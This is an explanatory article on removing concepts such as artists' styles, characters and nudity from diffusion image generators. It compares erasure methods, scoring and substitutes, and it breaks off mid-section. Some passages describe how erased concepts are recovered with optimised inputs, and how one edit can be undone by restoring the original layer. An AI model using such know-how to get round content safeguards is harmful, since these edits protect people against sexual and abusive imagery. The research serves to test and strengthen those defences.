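# Does removing a concept from a diffusion model erase the knowledge or only hide it?

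## What does it mean to remove a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, the target concept, but still produces everything else. The target concept may be an artist's style, a cartoon character, a living person's face, a kind of object, or nudity. The generators are text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. They turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Erasure usually changes the model's parameters, the hundreds of millions of numbers set during training, so the edited model can be compared with the original model.

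An edited model that no longer draws the target concept may still be able to draw it. Whether it can depends on how the model generates images.

### From noise to picture

Developers train a diffusion model by having it undo damage. They take a picture, mix random noise into it, and have a neural network, the denoiser, predict the noise from the mixture. At noise level t the mixture is

noisy picture = α(t) × picture + σ(t) × noise

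where α shrinks and σ grows as t rises, until hardly anything but noise remains. Training adjusts the denoiser's parameters to make the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise as small as possible. Generation runs the other way. The program starts from pure noise, subtracts some of what the denoiser predicts, hands the slightly cleaner result back to the denoiser, and repeats this for a few dozen steps.

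Adding and removing noise on raw pixels is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder network shrinks each training picture to a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The noising and denoising happen in this space, and a decoder network turns the finished latent back into pixels. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, about a fiftieth as many numbers as the original.

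A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The first Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each location in the half-finished picture supplies a query vector Q, each word supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the key vectors. The better a location's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the layer adds to that location.

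Other layers don't take the text as input. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was in the prompt. Self-attention, through which parts of the picture influence one another, contributed to the car's features in both. The comparison covers only one object, but it suggests that some of what a denoiser needs to draw a car lies outside the layers that take the text as input.

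One more piece of machinery matters for everything that follows. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to make a model follow its condition more closely. During training they blanked out the condition (in a text-to-image model, the caption) on a random share of the examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. During generation the program computes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

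guided prediction = e(no text) + s × (e(text) − e(no text))

Here e(text) is the noise that the denoiser predicts for the current latent given the prompt, e(no text) is its prediction for the same latent given an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as 1 + w.) At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, each step goes further towards the prompt than the ordinary prediction would take it. Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 in their tests of image quality, which gives 7.5 × e(text) − 6.5 × e(no text). A high scale makes the pictures less varied, as the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

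### Which concepts, and why remove them

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a content category, identity or visual attribute that a person can describe in text and recognise in a picture. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition that covers abstract notions such as "freedom" as well as the Eiffel Tower and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The narrower definition fits the experiments better, because they require someone to judge whether a picture contains the concept, which nobody can do reliably for freedom.

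Copyright was one of the first reasons for removing concepts. Users of Stable Diffusion found that adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to a prompt often gave a passable imitation, and in January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI and other companies. That case is still undecided, and its next major hearing is scheduled for 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). Disney, Universal and Warner Bros sued the image company Midjourney in 2025 over characters such as Yoda, Bugs Bunny and Bart Simpson. According to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), the studios object both to the use of their images in training and to the pictures that users can then make. Concept erasure could help only with the second complaint, because the training has already happened.

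Preventing sexual content and protecting people's likenesses are more serious reasons for removing a concept, and they often overlap. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the surge in fake intimate images of real people to a few image generators whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography and then published the parameters. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It also points out that a generator can combine concepts it learned separately. A model may therefore still be able to produce abusive images even if its developer deletes all such images from the training data, which is a reason to control concepts as well as data.

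### Why edit the parameters

A developer who wants to remove a concept has alternatives to editing the model, some of which take less work and some more. The easiest is a filter that checks each finished picture. Stability AI shipped one with Stable Diffusion, but Kamachee and colleagues note that anyone who had downloaded the system could trivially disable it. Steering the generation process away from the concept at run time has the same weakness, because the user can delete the few lines of code that do the steering.

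The opposite extreme is to retrain the model without the offending data. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through versions 1.4 and 2.0, and a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filtering at that scale presumably misses some explicit pictures. A model trained from scratch without the target concept (a retrained reference) is the natural ideal against which to judge an edit, but Stable Diffusion 2.0 fell well short of that ideal.

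Editing promises much of the benefit for very little of the work. Gandikota and colleagues made each of their edits with 1,000 small training updates and no new pictures, and their edit against nudity reduced the count on the same prompts to 134. Researchers have since developed dozens of other methods, some of which need no training at all. Xie and colleagues distinguish all these methods from machine unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples. Concept erasure instead targets a concept such as "Van Gogh", which the model may have learned from thousands of pictures that nobody has listed.

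The selling point was that an edit is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, so anyone who copies the model also gets the edit. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their method removes concepts permanently, so that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the body of the paper they wrote only that users cannot "easily" get round the edit, and on their project page they called it "not easy to circumvent". That is a far weaker claim, and much of the later research on concept erasure has gone into measuring how hard these edits are to circumvent.

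### How researchers score an edit

Researchers usually test removal by prompting the model for the removed concept to see whether it appears, then prompting for other things to see whether they still look right.

To test whether an object has been removed, researchers run an image classifier on the edited model's pictures. Gandikota and colleagues took ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and made ten edited models, each with one class removed. They generated 500 pictures per class and counted how often a standard classifier gave that class as its top prediction. On average, this detection rate fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the results varied widely. The rate for French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, while the rate for churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. The rate for cassette players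 was only 15.6% before the edit. For that reason, some papers, including *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), report the rate after the edit as a fraction of the rate before it.

Checking for nudity requires a specialised detector, usually NudeNet, and a threshold. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts a picture as nude if the detector gives any relevant body part a probability above 0.45. Style is even harder to judge. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works by that artist averaged only 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21, and the edited model's pictures 1.12.

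The other common measure is the CLIP score. CLIP turns a picture into one vector and a text into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. A low score against the target's name suggests that the target is absent, and a high score on unrelated prompts suggests that the model still follows them. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), unedited Stable Diffusion averages 31.5 on everyday captions. Gandikota and colleagues report 0.159 for a nearly identical model, or 15.9 on the same scale, so scores are comparable only within a study. The score also doesn't fall to zero when the target is missing. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven edits and found scores between 19.6 and 24.3 for the erased concepts, against 28.8 to 31.2 for unrelated ones. The two measures can also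 disagree. The edit with the highest CLIP score for the erased concept, 24.3, had one of the lowest detection rates, 0.6%.

These scores are subject to ordinary measurement error. After an edit against cats, the prompt "cat" may produce a dog that the classifier still labels a cat. The choice of prompts can also hide side effects. Researchers often test with general captions, which seldom mention concepts close to the target, so they can miss an edit against "gun" that also spoils "camera", as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns. Gandikota and colleagues did test some loosely related concepts, and found that average detection of the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2% in their ten edited models.

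The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. Of 23 erasure methods that Li and colleagues list, 20 have versions for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, but only seven have versions for the newer flow-matching models. In those models, the network predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise.

Better detectors and broader prompts would fix most of this, but not the main limitation, which is that every score describes only the pictures the model made from the inputs somebody chose. A detection rate of zero for "a photo of a dog" establishes suppression, meaning that the target no longer appears under ordinary prompts. Removal is the stronger claim that no input would bring the target back.

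### The missing dog

Suppose a researcher edits a model to erase dogs and then prompts it for a dog. Lu and colleagues describe the typical result as a coherent, well-made picture with no dog in it. Has the edit erased the model's knowledge of dogs, or only hidden it?

A denoiser turns noise into a plausible picture whatever the prompt. An ordinary diffusion model returns a tidy picture even for a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk", and a model never trained on pictures of dogs would presumably do much the same when prompted for a dog. The edited model's tidy picture is therefore consistent with forgetting, but it doesn't show what else the model could have produced.

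Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit might work. The first, avoidance, redirects the model's guidance so that the word "dog" no longer leads to dogs, though the parameters retain the ability to draw them. The second, destruction, makes pictures of dogs improbable regardless of the prompt. The word still guides the model in the same direction as before, but the model produces something similar that it can still draw.

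Under the guidance formula, an edit can fit the first account just by making e("dog") equal to e(no text). The difference between them is then zero at any guidance scale, so the model draws whatever it would have drawn from an empty prompt, even if the denoiser can still finish a half-formed dog. Both accounts predict a low detection rate for the prompt "dog", so telling them apart takes a recovery test, which tries to get the target out of the edited model by some other route. In one such test, Lu and colleagues took an edit that had cut the detection rate to 4.4% when they asked for the erased concepts by name. When they replaced the name with an optimised input, the rate rose to 71.2%.

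## How do parameter edits remove a concept?

That test used Unified Concept Editing, which changes only the matrices through which the prompt's words influence the picture. Other edits retrain most of the denoiser, and one sets some of its weights to zero. These differences matter because an edit can't remove anything from weights it doesn't change. Most published recovery tests use methods from 2023 to 2025.

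### Reversing the pull of a name

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It runs classifier-free guidance backwards, training the model to reverse the difference that the target's name makes to the noise prediction. Training aims for the prediction

new e(target) = e(no text) − η × (e(target) − e(no text))

where both predictions on the right come from the original model and η sets the strength of the edit. Gandikota and colleagues mostly used η = 1, with η = 3 as a stronger setting.

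Training uses two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one being trained. At each update, the trained copy partly denoises a latent, prompted with the target's name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this latent twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions. The optimiser adjusts the trained copy to move its own prediction for the name towards the result. All the training material comes from the original model's knowledge of the target.

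The formula has a justification in probability. Subtracting the predicted noise moves a picture towards what the model considers probable. By Bayes' rule, the extra movement that comes from adding the name to the prompt raises p(target | picture), the probability that the picture shows the target. A model that reverses this movement favours pictures in proportion to

p(picture) / p(target | picture)^η

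so the more clearly the original model would recognise the target in a picture, the less likely that picture becomes. (Strictly, the argument applies to each noise level separately.)

Suppose that for one of the 16,384 numbers in a noise prediction from the first Stable Diffusion, the original model has e(no text) = 0.2 and e(target) = 0.5. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With η = 1, ESD trains the prediction for the name towards 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the no-text prediction stays at 0.2, the guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05. An edit that only made the name meaningless would have given 0.2, so after ESD the name still affects the model, pushing the prediction away from the target.

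Real edited models will differ from this example. The training objective covers only the prediction for the target's name, so the no-text prediction can also change, because it uses the same weights. After a thousand small updates, the prediction for the target's name may also still be well short of −0.1.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the denoiser's other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists' styles, because it acts mainly when the prompt contains the artist's name. When they removed Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles lost some of the same features. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, because the model may draw nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

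ESD-u changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, but the erasure may still not generalize to all prompts because each training update uses the target's name. For this reason, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* that ESD suppresses a concept only when the prompt names it.

### Overwriting a concept with a broader one

ESD doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of the target. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues have the user choose an anchor concept to replace it before training. The anchor is either a broader category or something similar to the target, and training makes the model treat the target's name as if it meant the anchor. In their experiments, the anchor was "cat" for Grumpy Cat, "dog" for Snoopy, "fish" for Nemo and "robot" for R2D2.

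To remove Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, and the original model drew 1,000 pictures from them. They then made a second version of each prompt, with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". During training, the program adds noise to one of the cat pictures, and the network predicts that noise under both prompts. The loss is the distance between the two predictions:

loss = ‖e(cat prompt) − new e(Grumpy Cat prompt)‖

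Training reduces this distance by changing only the second prediction. The formal aim is to match two distributions of pictures by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Comparing noise predictions is enough to do this because each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution of fixed width, and two such Gaussians differ only in their means.

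In the one-number example, suppose the prediction for the anchor, "cat", is 0.4. After a perfect edit, the guided prediction for the target's name is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.7, the same as if the user had typed "cat".

To save memory, Kumari and colleagues took the prediction for the cat prompt from the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, assuming that this prediction would hardly change. They also added a loss term that trains the model on ordinary cat prompts with their pictures, because "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat" and the edit could otherwise affect ordinary cats too. A simpler variant, which pairs "Grumpy Cat" captions with the cat pictures and then trains in the usual way, learned more slowly and did worse on Nemo and R2D2.

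"Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" compares edits to three sets of weights. Changing only the word embeddings in the text encoder removed the target when the prompt used its exact name, but misspellings such as "Van Gough" and "Nemoo" still produced it. Changing the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers was more effective against misspellings. Changing the whole denoiser worked best against memorised pictures, which are training images that the model reproduces almost exactly. Across eight captions that triggered such copies, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. An edit takes about five minutes.

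All the training pictures show the anchor, so the model is never trained on half-finished pictures of the target. Kumari and colleagues also tried training on pictures of the target, which slightly improved results for styles but worsened them for characters.

### Solving for the new weights directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, exploit the fact that the first thing a cross-attention layer does with a word is very simple. It multiplies the word's vector c by one matrix to get the key and by another to get the value. UCE replaces these two matrices in every cross-attention layer. For each of them, it looks for the new matrix W that minimises

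Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

Here W_old is the original matrix, E is the list of concepts to edit, cᵢ* is the vector for the substitute the designer chose for cᵢ, and P is the list of concepts to preserve. The first sum is small if each target's name now produces the key or value that its substitute produced before the edit. The second is small if the preserved concepts produce the same output as before.

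The expression is quadratic in W, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

W = (Σ_E W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) × (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space of word vectors, which a short list can't do. Many versions therefore add a third term, λ‖W − W_old‖², to the expression. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, points out that this term guarantees that the inverse exists and helps preserve other concepts.

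A toy matrix with a single row of two numbers shows what such an edit does. Let W_old = (3, 1), let the target be c = (1, 0), and let the substitute be c* = (0, 1), which is also the only preserved concept. The original matrix gives 3 for the target and 1 for the substitute. The formula gives W = (1, 1), so both now produce 1. A related concept that is not preserved, say (0.8, 0.6), falls from 3 to 1.4. The input (2, 1) now produces 3, the target's original output. In a real model, one input would have to reproduce the target's original outputs in dozens of much larger matrices at once, so the match would usually be only approximate.

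Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues substitute "art" for an artist's style. For nudity they substitute the empty prompt, which should bring e(nudity) close to e(no text). They can erase many concepts in a single calculation, but the model's pictures stop matching unrelated prompts at some point between 100 and 500 erased artists.

UCE leaves every other weight in the denoiser unchanged, including those in the self-attention layers. It also leaves the text encoder unchanged, while *ReFACT*, another closed-form method, edits the encoder instead, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

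### Making the pictures themselves less likely

ESD, concept ablation and UCE change how the model responds to the target's name, while gradient ascent and task vectors start from pictures of the target.

Gradient ascent adjusts the model's weights to increase the error in its noise prediction on pictures of the target. A higher error on a picture corresponds roughly to a lower probability of generating pictures like it. Lu and colleagues include this direct approach among their seven edits.

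It is hard to know when to stop, because an error can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. Kumari and colleagues used a version with a cap as a baseline for concept ablation:

loss = max(1 − L, 0) + λ‖new weights − old weights‖²

L is the error on pictures of the target. The first term stops driving L up once it reaches 1, which is about the error, averaged over the numbers in the latent, of a network that always predicts zero noise. The second term discourages large changes to the weights. Even so, the edited model's pictures gradually turned into noise as training went on, and its pictures of closely related concepts got worse.

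Pham and colleagues lower the likelihood less directly. They begin by doing the opposite of erasure, fine-tuning the denoiser for 1,000 steps on 30 pictures of the target. Half of these are real and half come from the model itself. The difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original weights is the task vector, τ, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original:

edited weights = original weights − α × τ

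If fine-tuning moves a weight from 1.00 to 1.02, τ is 0.02 for that weight, and an edit of strength α = 2 sets it to 0.96.

The images used to fine-tune the model for a task vector all have empty captions, so the edit doesn't use the target's name. ESD instead changes the model's prediction for the name, and it steers generation away from the target best when the prediction without text, e(no text), stays the same. A task vector should make the target less likely even when the prompt is empty, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues call destruction.

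Pham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a task vector in a small model that draws handwritten digits. Before any edit, a classifier recognised the digit 0 in 98.2% of the pictures that should have shown it. Fine-tuning the model to respond to "0" with other digits reduced this to 1.4%, and a task vector reduced it to 0.4%. The classifier recognised the other digits 97.3% of the time after either edit, so the two edits differ little on the usual scores.

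Subtracting a task vector is an extrapolation. Fine-tuning moves the original weights in a direction that reduces the training error, and the edit moves them in the opposite direction, to a point where the model was never trained. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear when this works. With a small α, other inputs may still produce the target, and a large α damages unrelated images.

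To choose the edit's strength, α, they search for 100 different word vectors that make the original model draw the target, including many that are far from the vector for its name. They then look for an α at which these vectors no longer produce the target but unrelated prompts still work. They can also leave some blocks of the denoiser unedited, and the best choice of blocks varies with the target. So although the edit's direction doesn't depend on any prompt, its strength depends on which vectors the search finds.

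### Deleting weights

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) removes concepts by pruning about 0.12% of the model's weights, which means setting them to zero. These weights are in the feed-forward layers, which come after the attention layers and process each location in the picture separately. Each feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, and the method prunes only the second. Pruning the first matrix or the cross-attention matrices was less effective in the paper's experiments.

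The method compares two sets of prompts, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", with many objects in place of the cat. For each set, it gives every weight a score:

score = |weight| × size of the activation that the weight multiplies

An activation is a number that the network computes on the way to its output. Its size here means its combined magnitude over all the prompts in the set. The method marks a weight for deletion if its score with the Van Gogh prompts is among the highest for the output number it feeds and is also higher than its score with the plain prompts.

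Suppose a weight is −0.4 and the activation it multiplies has size 5 when the prompt mentions Van Gogh and 2 when it doesn't. The scores are 2.0 and 0.8, so the weight meets the second condition. Both scores use the same weight, so this condition only tests whether mentioning Van Gogh makes the activation larger.

The cut-off for a high score varies by concept, from the top 0.5% to the top 5%. Chavhan and colleagues repeat the selection over the early denoising steps (the first 10 of 50 are usually enough) and delete every weight selected in at least one of them. These weights stay deleted for all 50 steps.

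This is the only one of these edits that literally deletes something. But a weight can meet the conditions without being exclusive to Van Gogh, and the rest of the model's knowledge of Van Gogh may be in weights that don't meet them.

### Closing the gaps in earlier edits

A text encoder spreads information between words, so the rest of a prompt can evoke a puppy even without the vector for "puppy". *MACE*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues, addresses this with a closed-form edit that makes the surrounding words behave as if the prompt had contained a broader or more generic term. A small trainable add-on for each concept then suppresses the attention between the target's own words and the part of the picture where the target would appear. A second closed-form step merges up to 100 of these add-ons into the key and value matrices.

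*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the gap shown by the input (2, 1) in the toy case. Its method, RECE, applies UCE, then calculates the word vector for which the new matrices' output is closest to the old matrices' output for the target, and erases that vector too. It does this for three rounds for nudity and one for an artist's style. A penalty keeps the vectors small to protect other concepts. RECE takes about three seconds.

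*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) finds such inputs by alternating between training the model to erase the target and searching for a new word vector that brings it back. This produces a collection of vectors but badly damages the model. STEREO then returns to the original model and fine-tunes it once, steering it away from the target's name and all the collected vectors and towards a set of anchor concepts.

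### Methods in 2026

The older edits are still standard comparisons. Wu, Lu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, tested their method against ESD, concept ablation, UCE and RECE, along with newer methods such as SPEED. SPEED is a closed-form edit like UCE, but it changes the matrix only in directions that have almost no effect on the preserved concepts. Wu and colleagues adapt SPEED to requests that arrive one at a time. Their version prevents later edits from altering the shared substitute (for celebrities, "a person"). Where edits interfere, it also prevents later edits from changing the output in the same directions as earlier edits.

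Researchers have also looked for better ways to choose the substitute. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) selects one automatically, based on which concepts the text encoder represents as similar. *SuMa* (2025) replaces a group of directions associated with the target, rather than a single vector, with those of a similar concept, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. *AEGIS* finds the substitute by optimisation, so the result need not correspond to any concept that a person would pick.

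Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two newer image generators, process words and picture locations in the same attention layers, so they lack the separate cross-attention layers that UCE and ESD-x were built around. FLUX also has 12 billion parameters, so fine-tuning it takes a lot of compute. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) instead replace a single layer, the one that passes the text encoder's output to the rest of the model. They train the new layer to reproduce the old layer's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then find and redirect the features that respond to the target's name. The same approach works on Infinity, a non-diffusion model that predicts a picture at successively finer scales.

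Kumar and colleagues say this edit can't be removed even by someone who has the weights. That can be true only if the original layer is secret. But FLUX is already public, so anyone could copy the original layer back. The rest of the network would still work because the edit didn't change it.

The table covers the methods from 2023 to 2025. "Left open" means the designer doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the target.

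| Method | Weights changed | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Left open |
| ESD-u | All the denoiser's layers except cross-attention | Left open |
| Concept ablation | Cross-attention keys and values, word embeddings, or the whole denoiser | Chosen: the anchor concept |
| UCE | Cross-attention key and value matrices | Chosen: for example "art", or the empty prompt |
| Gradient ascent | Varies; cross-attention in the baseline by Kumari and colleagues | Left open |
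| Task vector | The denoiser, sometimes without certain blocks | Left open |
| ConceptPrune | About 0.12% of all weights, in the feed-forward layers | Left open |
| MACE | Cross-attention key and value matrices | Chosen: a broader or generic concept |
| RECE | Cross-attention key and value matrices | Chosen, as in UCE |
| STEREO | The denoiser | Partly chosen: anchor concepts steer the edit |

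## What appears in place of the removed concept, and why?

What the edited model draws in place of the removed concept depends mainly on whether the designer chose an anchor. If so, the model usually draws the anchor or something close to it. Otherwise, it may draw something closely related to the removed concept or something unrelated.

### When the designer chooses the substitute

In the simplest case, concept ablation removes Grumpy Cat using "cat" as the anchor, so a successful edit should produce an ordinary cat. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a closed-form edit to turn Snoopy into a dog in the same way. The anchor doesn't have to be more general than the target. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, *SPEED* turns Wonder Woman into "woman", but it also turns Superman into Batman, another copyrighted character. In both cases the layout stays much the same.

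Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, tested anchors chosen without careful thought. They asked ChatGPT to name one substitute for each target and used its answers as the anchors in UCE. Some of the answers worked well. For the Eiffel Tower ChatGPT suggested "Paris", and the edited model drew views of the city. For bananas it suggested "fruit", and the model drew various fruits.

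Other anchors worked badly. "Internet Meme", the suggestion for Grumpy Cat, is hard to picture, and image quality dropped sharply. An anchor that includes the target can cause the model to keep producing it. With "impressionism", the suggestion for Monet, the edited model's paintings looked much like the original model's. With "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor for Van Gogh, the model produced starry nights, and with "Disney" as the anchor for Mickey Mouse, some pictures still resembled him.

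### When nobody chooses it

Fuchi and Takagi also ran ESD-x, which has no anchor. After they edited the model to remove Grumpy Cat, a prompt for a grumpy cat lying in the sun produced an unrelated building. Prompts for the Eiffel Tower also produced unrelated pictures. When they asked for a drawing of Mickey Mouse walking along a river, the output seemed to reflect the words "drawing" and "river" but not Mickey. They point out that something else should presumably have been walking there. A prompt for a painting in Monet's style produced photorealistic images, so the edit had removed the painting medium as well as Monet's style.

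ESD's training objective favours any picture that was probable without a prompt and doesn't show the target concept. A building and a cat both meet these conditions, so either can appear in the target's place.

Fuchi and Takagi's own method, also without an anchor, produces substitutes much closer to the removed concept. It applies gradient ascent to the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. The training data is four real pictures of the target, with captions such as "a photo of a" followed by its name. Training stops after four passes for proper nouns and five for common nouns, which takes less than ten seconds. Snoopy became a dog, Grumpy Cat became a cat, the Eiffel Tower became another tower, and bananas became something like another fruit.

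Their explanation is that the encoder places similar concepts close together, so a small change moves the target's name to a neighbour. That is plausible, but the result also depends on the training pictures. When they replaced the four real photographs of the Eiffel Tower with four generated ones, the name produced buildings instead of towers. With only two photographs, the Eiffel Tower still appeared in some of the results.

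Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, produces another kind of substitute. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, treat each denoising step as a move in a game and score the finished picture. A classifier that knows 20 classes, including cats, bears, statues and waterfalls, estimates the probability that the picture shows the target, and the reward is

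reward = 10 × (1 − p(target))

The edited model tends to replace the removed concept with another plausible subject. During training, a second network, the critic, predicts the reward from the half-finished image, and these predictions are used to identify which steps helped.

A picture earns close to the maximum reward whenever the classifier is confident that it doesn't show the target, regardless of which subject appears instead. But prompts like "A bear standing near an abandoned wooden cabin" also describe a setting, and the training starts from a model that can already draw cabins. Replacing the target with another subject is probably a smaller change than redrawing the whole scene.

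### What should appear instead?

The building and the ordinary cat both count as successes if the only test is whether Grumpy Cat is absent. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, argue that an edit must meet two requirements. For prompts that name the target, the edited model must not produce any picture the original model could have produced. For all other prompts, it must produce only pictures the original could have produced, or at least similar enough ones.

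Most prompts mention things besides the target, and the two requirements don't specify what should happen to them. Liu and colleagues distinguish five possible outcomes. The last column shows each outcome for the prompt about Grumpy Cat in the sun.

| Outcome | What the edited model returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The original picture with only the target removed or changed | The same sunny scene with a different cat |
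| Default | A fixed placeholder | A black image |
| NULL | What the original model draws when the target is deleted from the prompt | Its picture for "lying in the sun" |
| Replace | What the original model draws when something else takes the target's place in the prompt | Its picture for "a dog lying in the sun" |
| Any | Any picture that doesn't show the target | A building |

Liu and colleagues say that only Expectation fully meets both requirements. Default discards the rest of the prompt. NULL can still produce the target, because the remaining words may suggest it. Replace keeps the rest of the prompt, but that part of the image may differ from the original, and Any doesn't have to keep it.

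The acceptable replacement under Expectation depends on the target. If the target is Van Gogh's style, a picture of a man walking through wheat fields should show the same man and fields in a realistic style or another artist's. If it is nudity, the person should be clothed. For "A red apple on the table", the table may be empty or hold some other object. For "Blue oceans", there is nothing left to preserve, so even a solid colour or random noise is acceptable.

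Liu and colleagues admit that it is often hard to say which features belong to the target alone. For example, a different cat with Grumpy Cat's frown might or might not count as Grumpy Cat. They also compared the outcomes with pictures from five edited models, and none of the five methods did well on every target. ESD and Receler (which adds small erasing modules to the denoiser) failed to preserve the rest of the scene when removing parachutes. Receler and UCE seriously damaged picture quality in the parachute and nudity tests. Most methods did better on Van Gogh's style.

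In these terms, concept ablation trains the model towards Replace, because its target is the original model's response to a prompt containing the anchor. UCE with the empty prompt as its substitute comes closest to NULL. ESD and the reinforcement-learning reward only require Any.

Common scores can favour unrelated substitutes over better ones. Fuchi and Takagi compared CLIP scores for the name "Eiffel Tower". The original model scored 0.256. Their own method, which drew other towers, scored 0.212, and UCE, which drew Paris, scored 0.213. ESD-x, which drew unrelated pictures, scored 0.111. A lower score is usually taken to mean better erasure, so ESD-x did best, although its substitutes had the least to do with the prompt.

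Li and colleagues make a similar objection. Their edit turned Snoopy into a dog and lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.5 to 23.5, while MACE lowered it to 20.9 and RECE to 18.4. They argue that Snoopy was already gone at 23.5 and that pushing the score lower tends to damage other concepts. They measured the damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. For pictures of Pikachu made before and after Snoopy was removed, the FID was 16.8 with their method and 65.7 with MACE. But it was 22.0 with RECE, which had the lowest CLIP score for Snoopy, so a very low CLIP score doesn't always mean heavy damage.

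### How the anchor affects other concepts

The choice of anchor also determines how much the edit harms concepts it was not meant to change. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured this with 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They built each group around one class, such as the English springer, and added four classes that often appeared in a classifier's top ten guesses for generated images of that class. For example, "Clumber spaniel" was in the top ten for 315 of 500 generated images of English springers.

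For each edit, they generated 500 pictures per class and counted how often the classifier put the right class in its top five. The damage to a class is the drop in this rate:

damage = rate before the edit − rate after the edit

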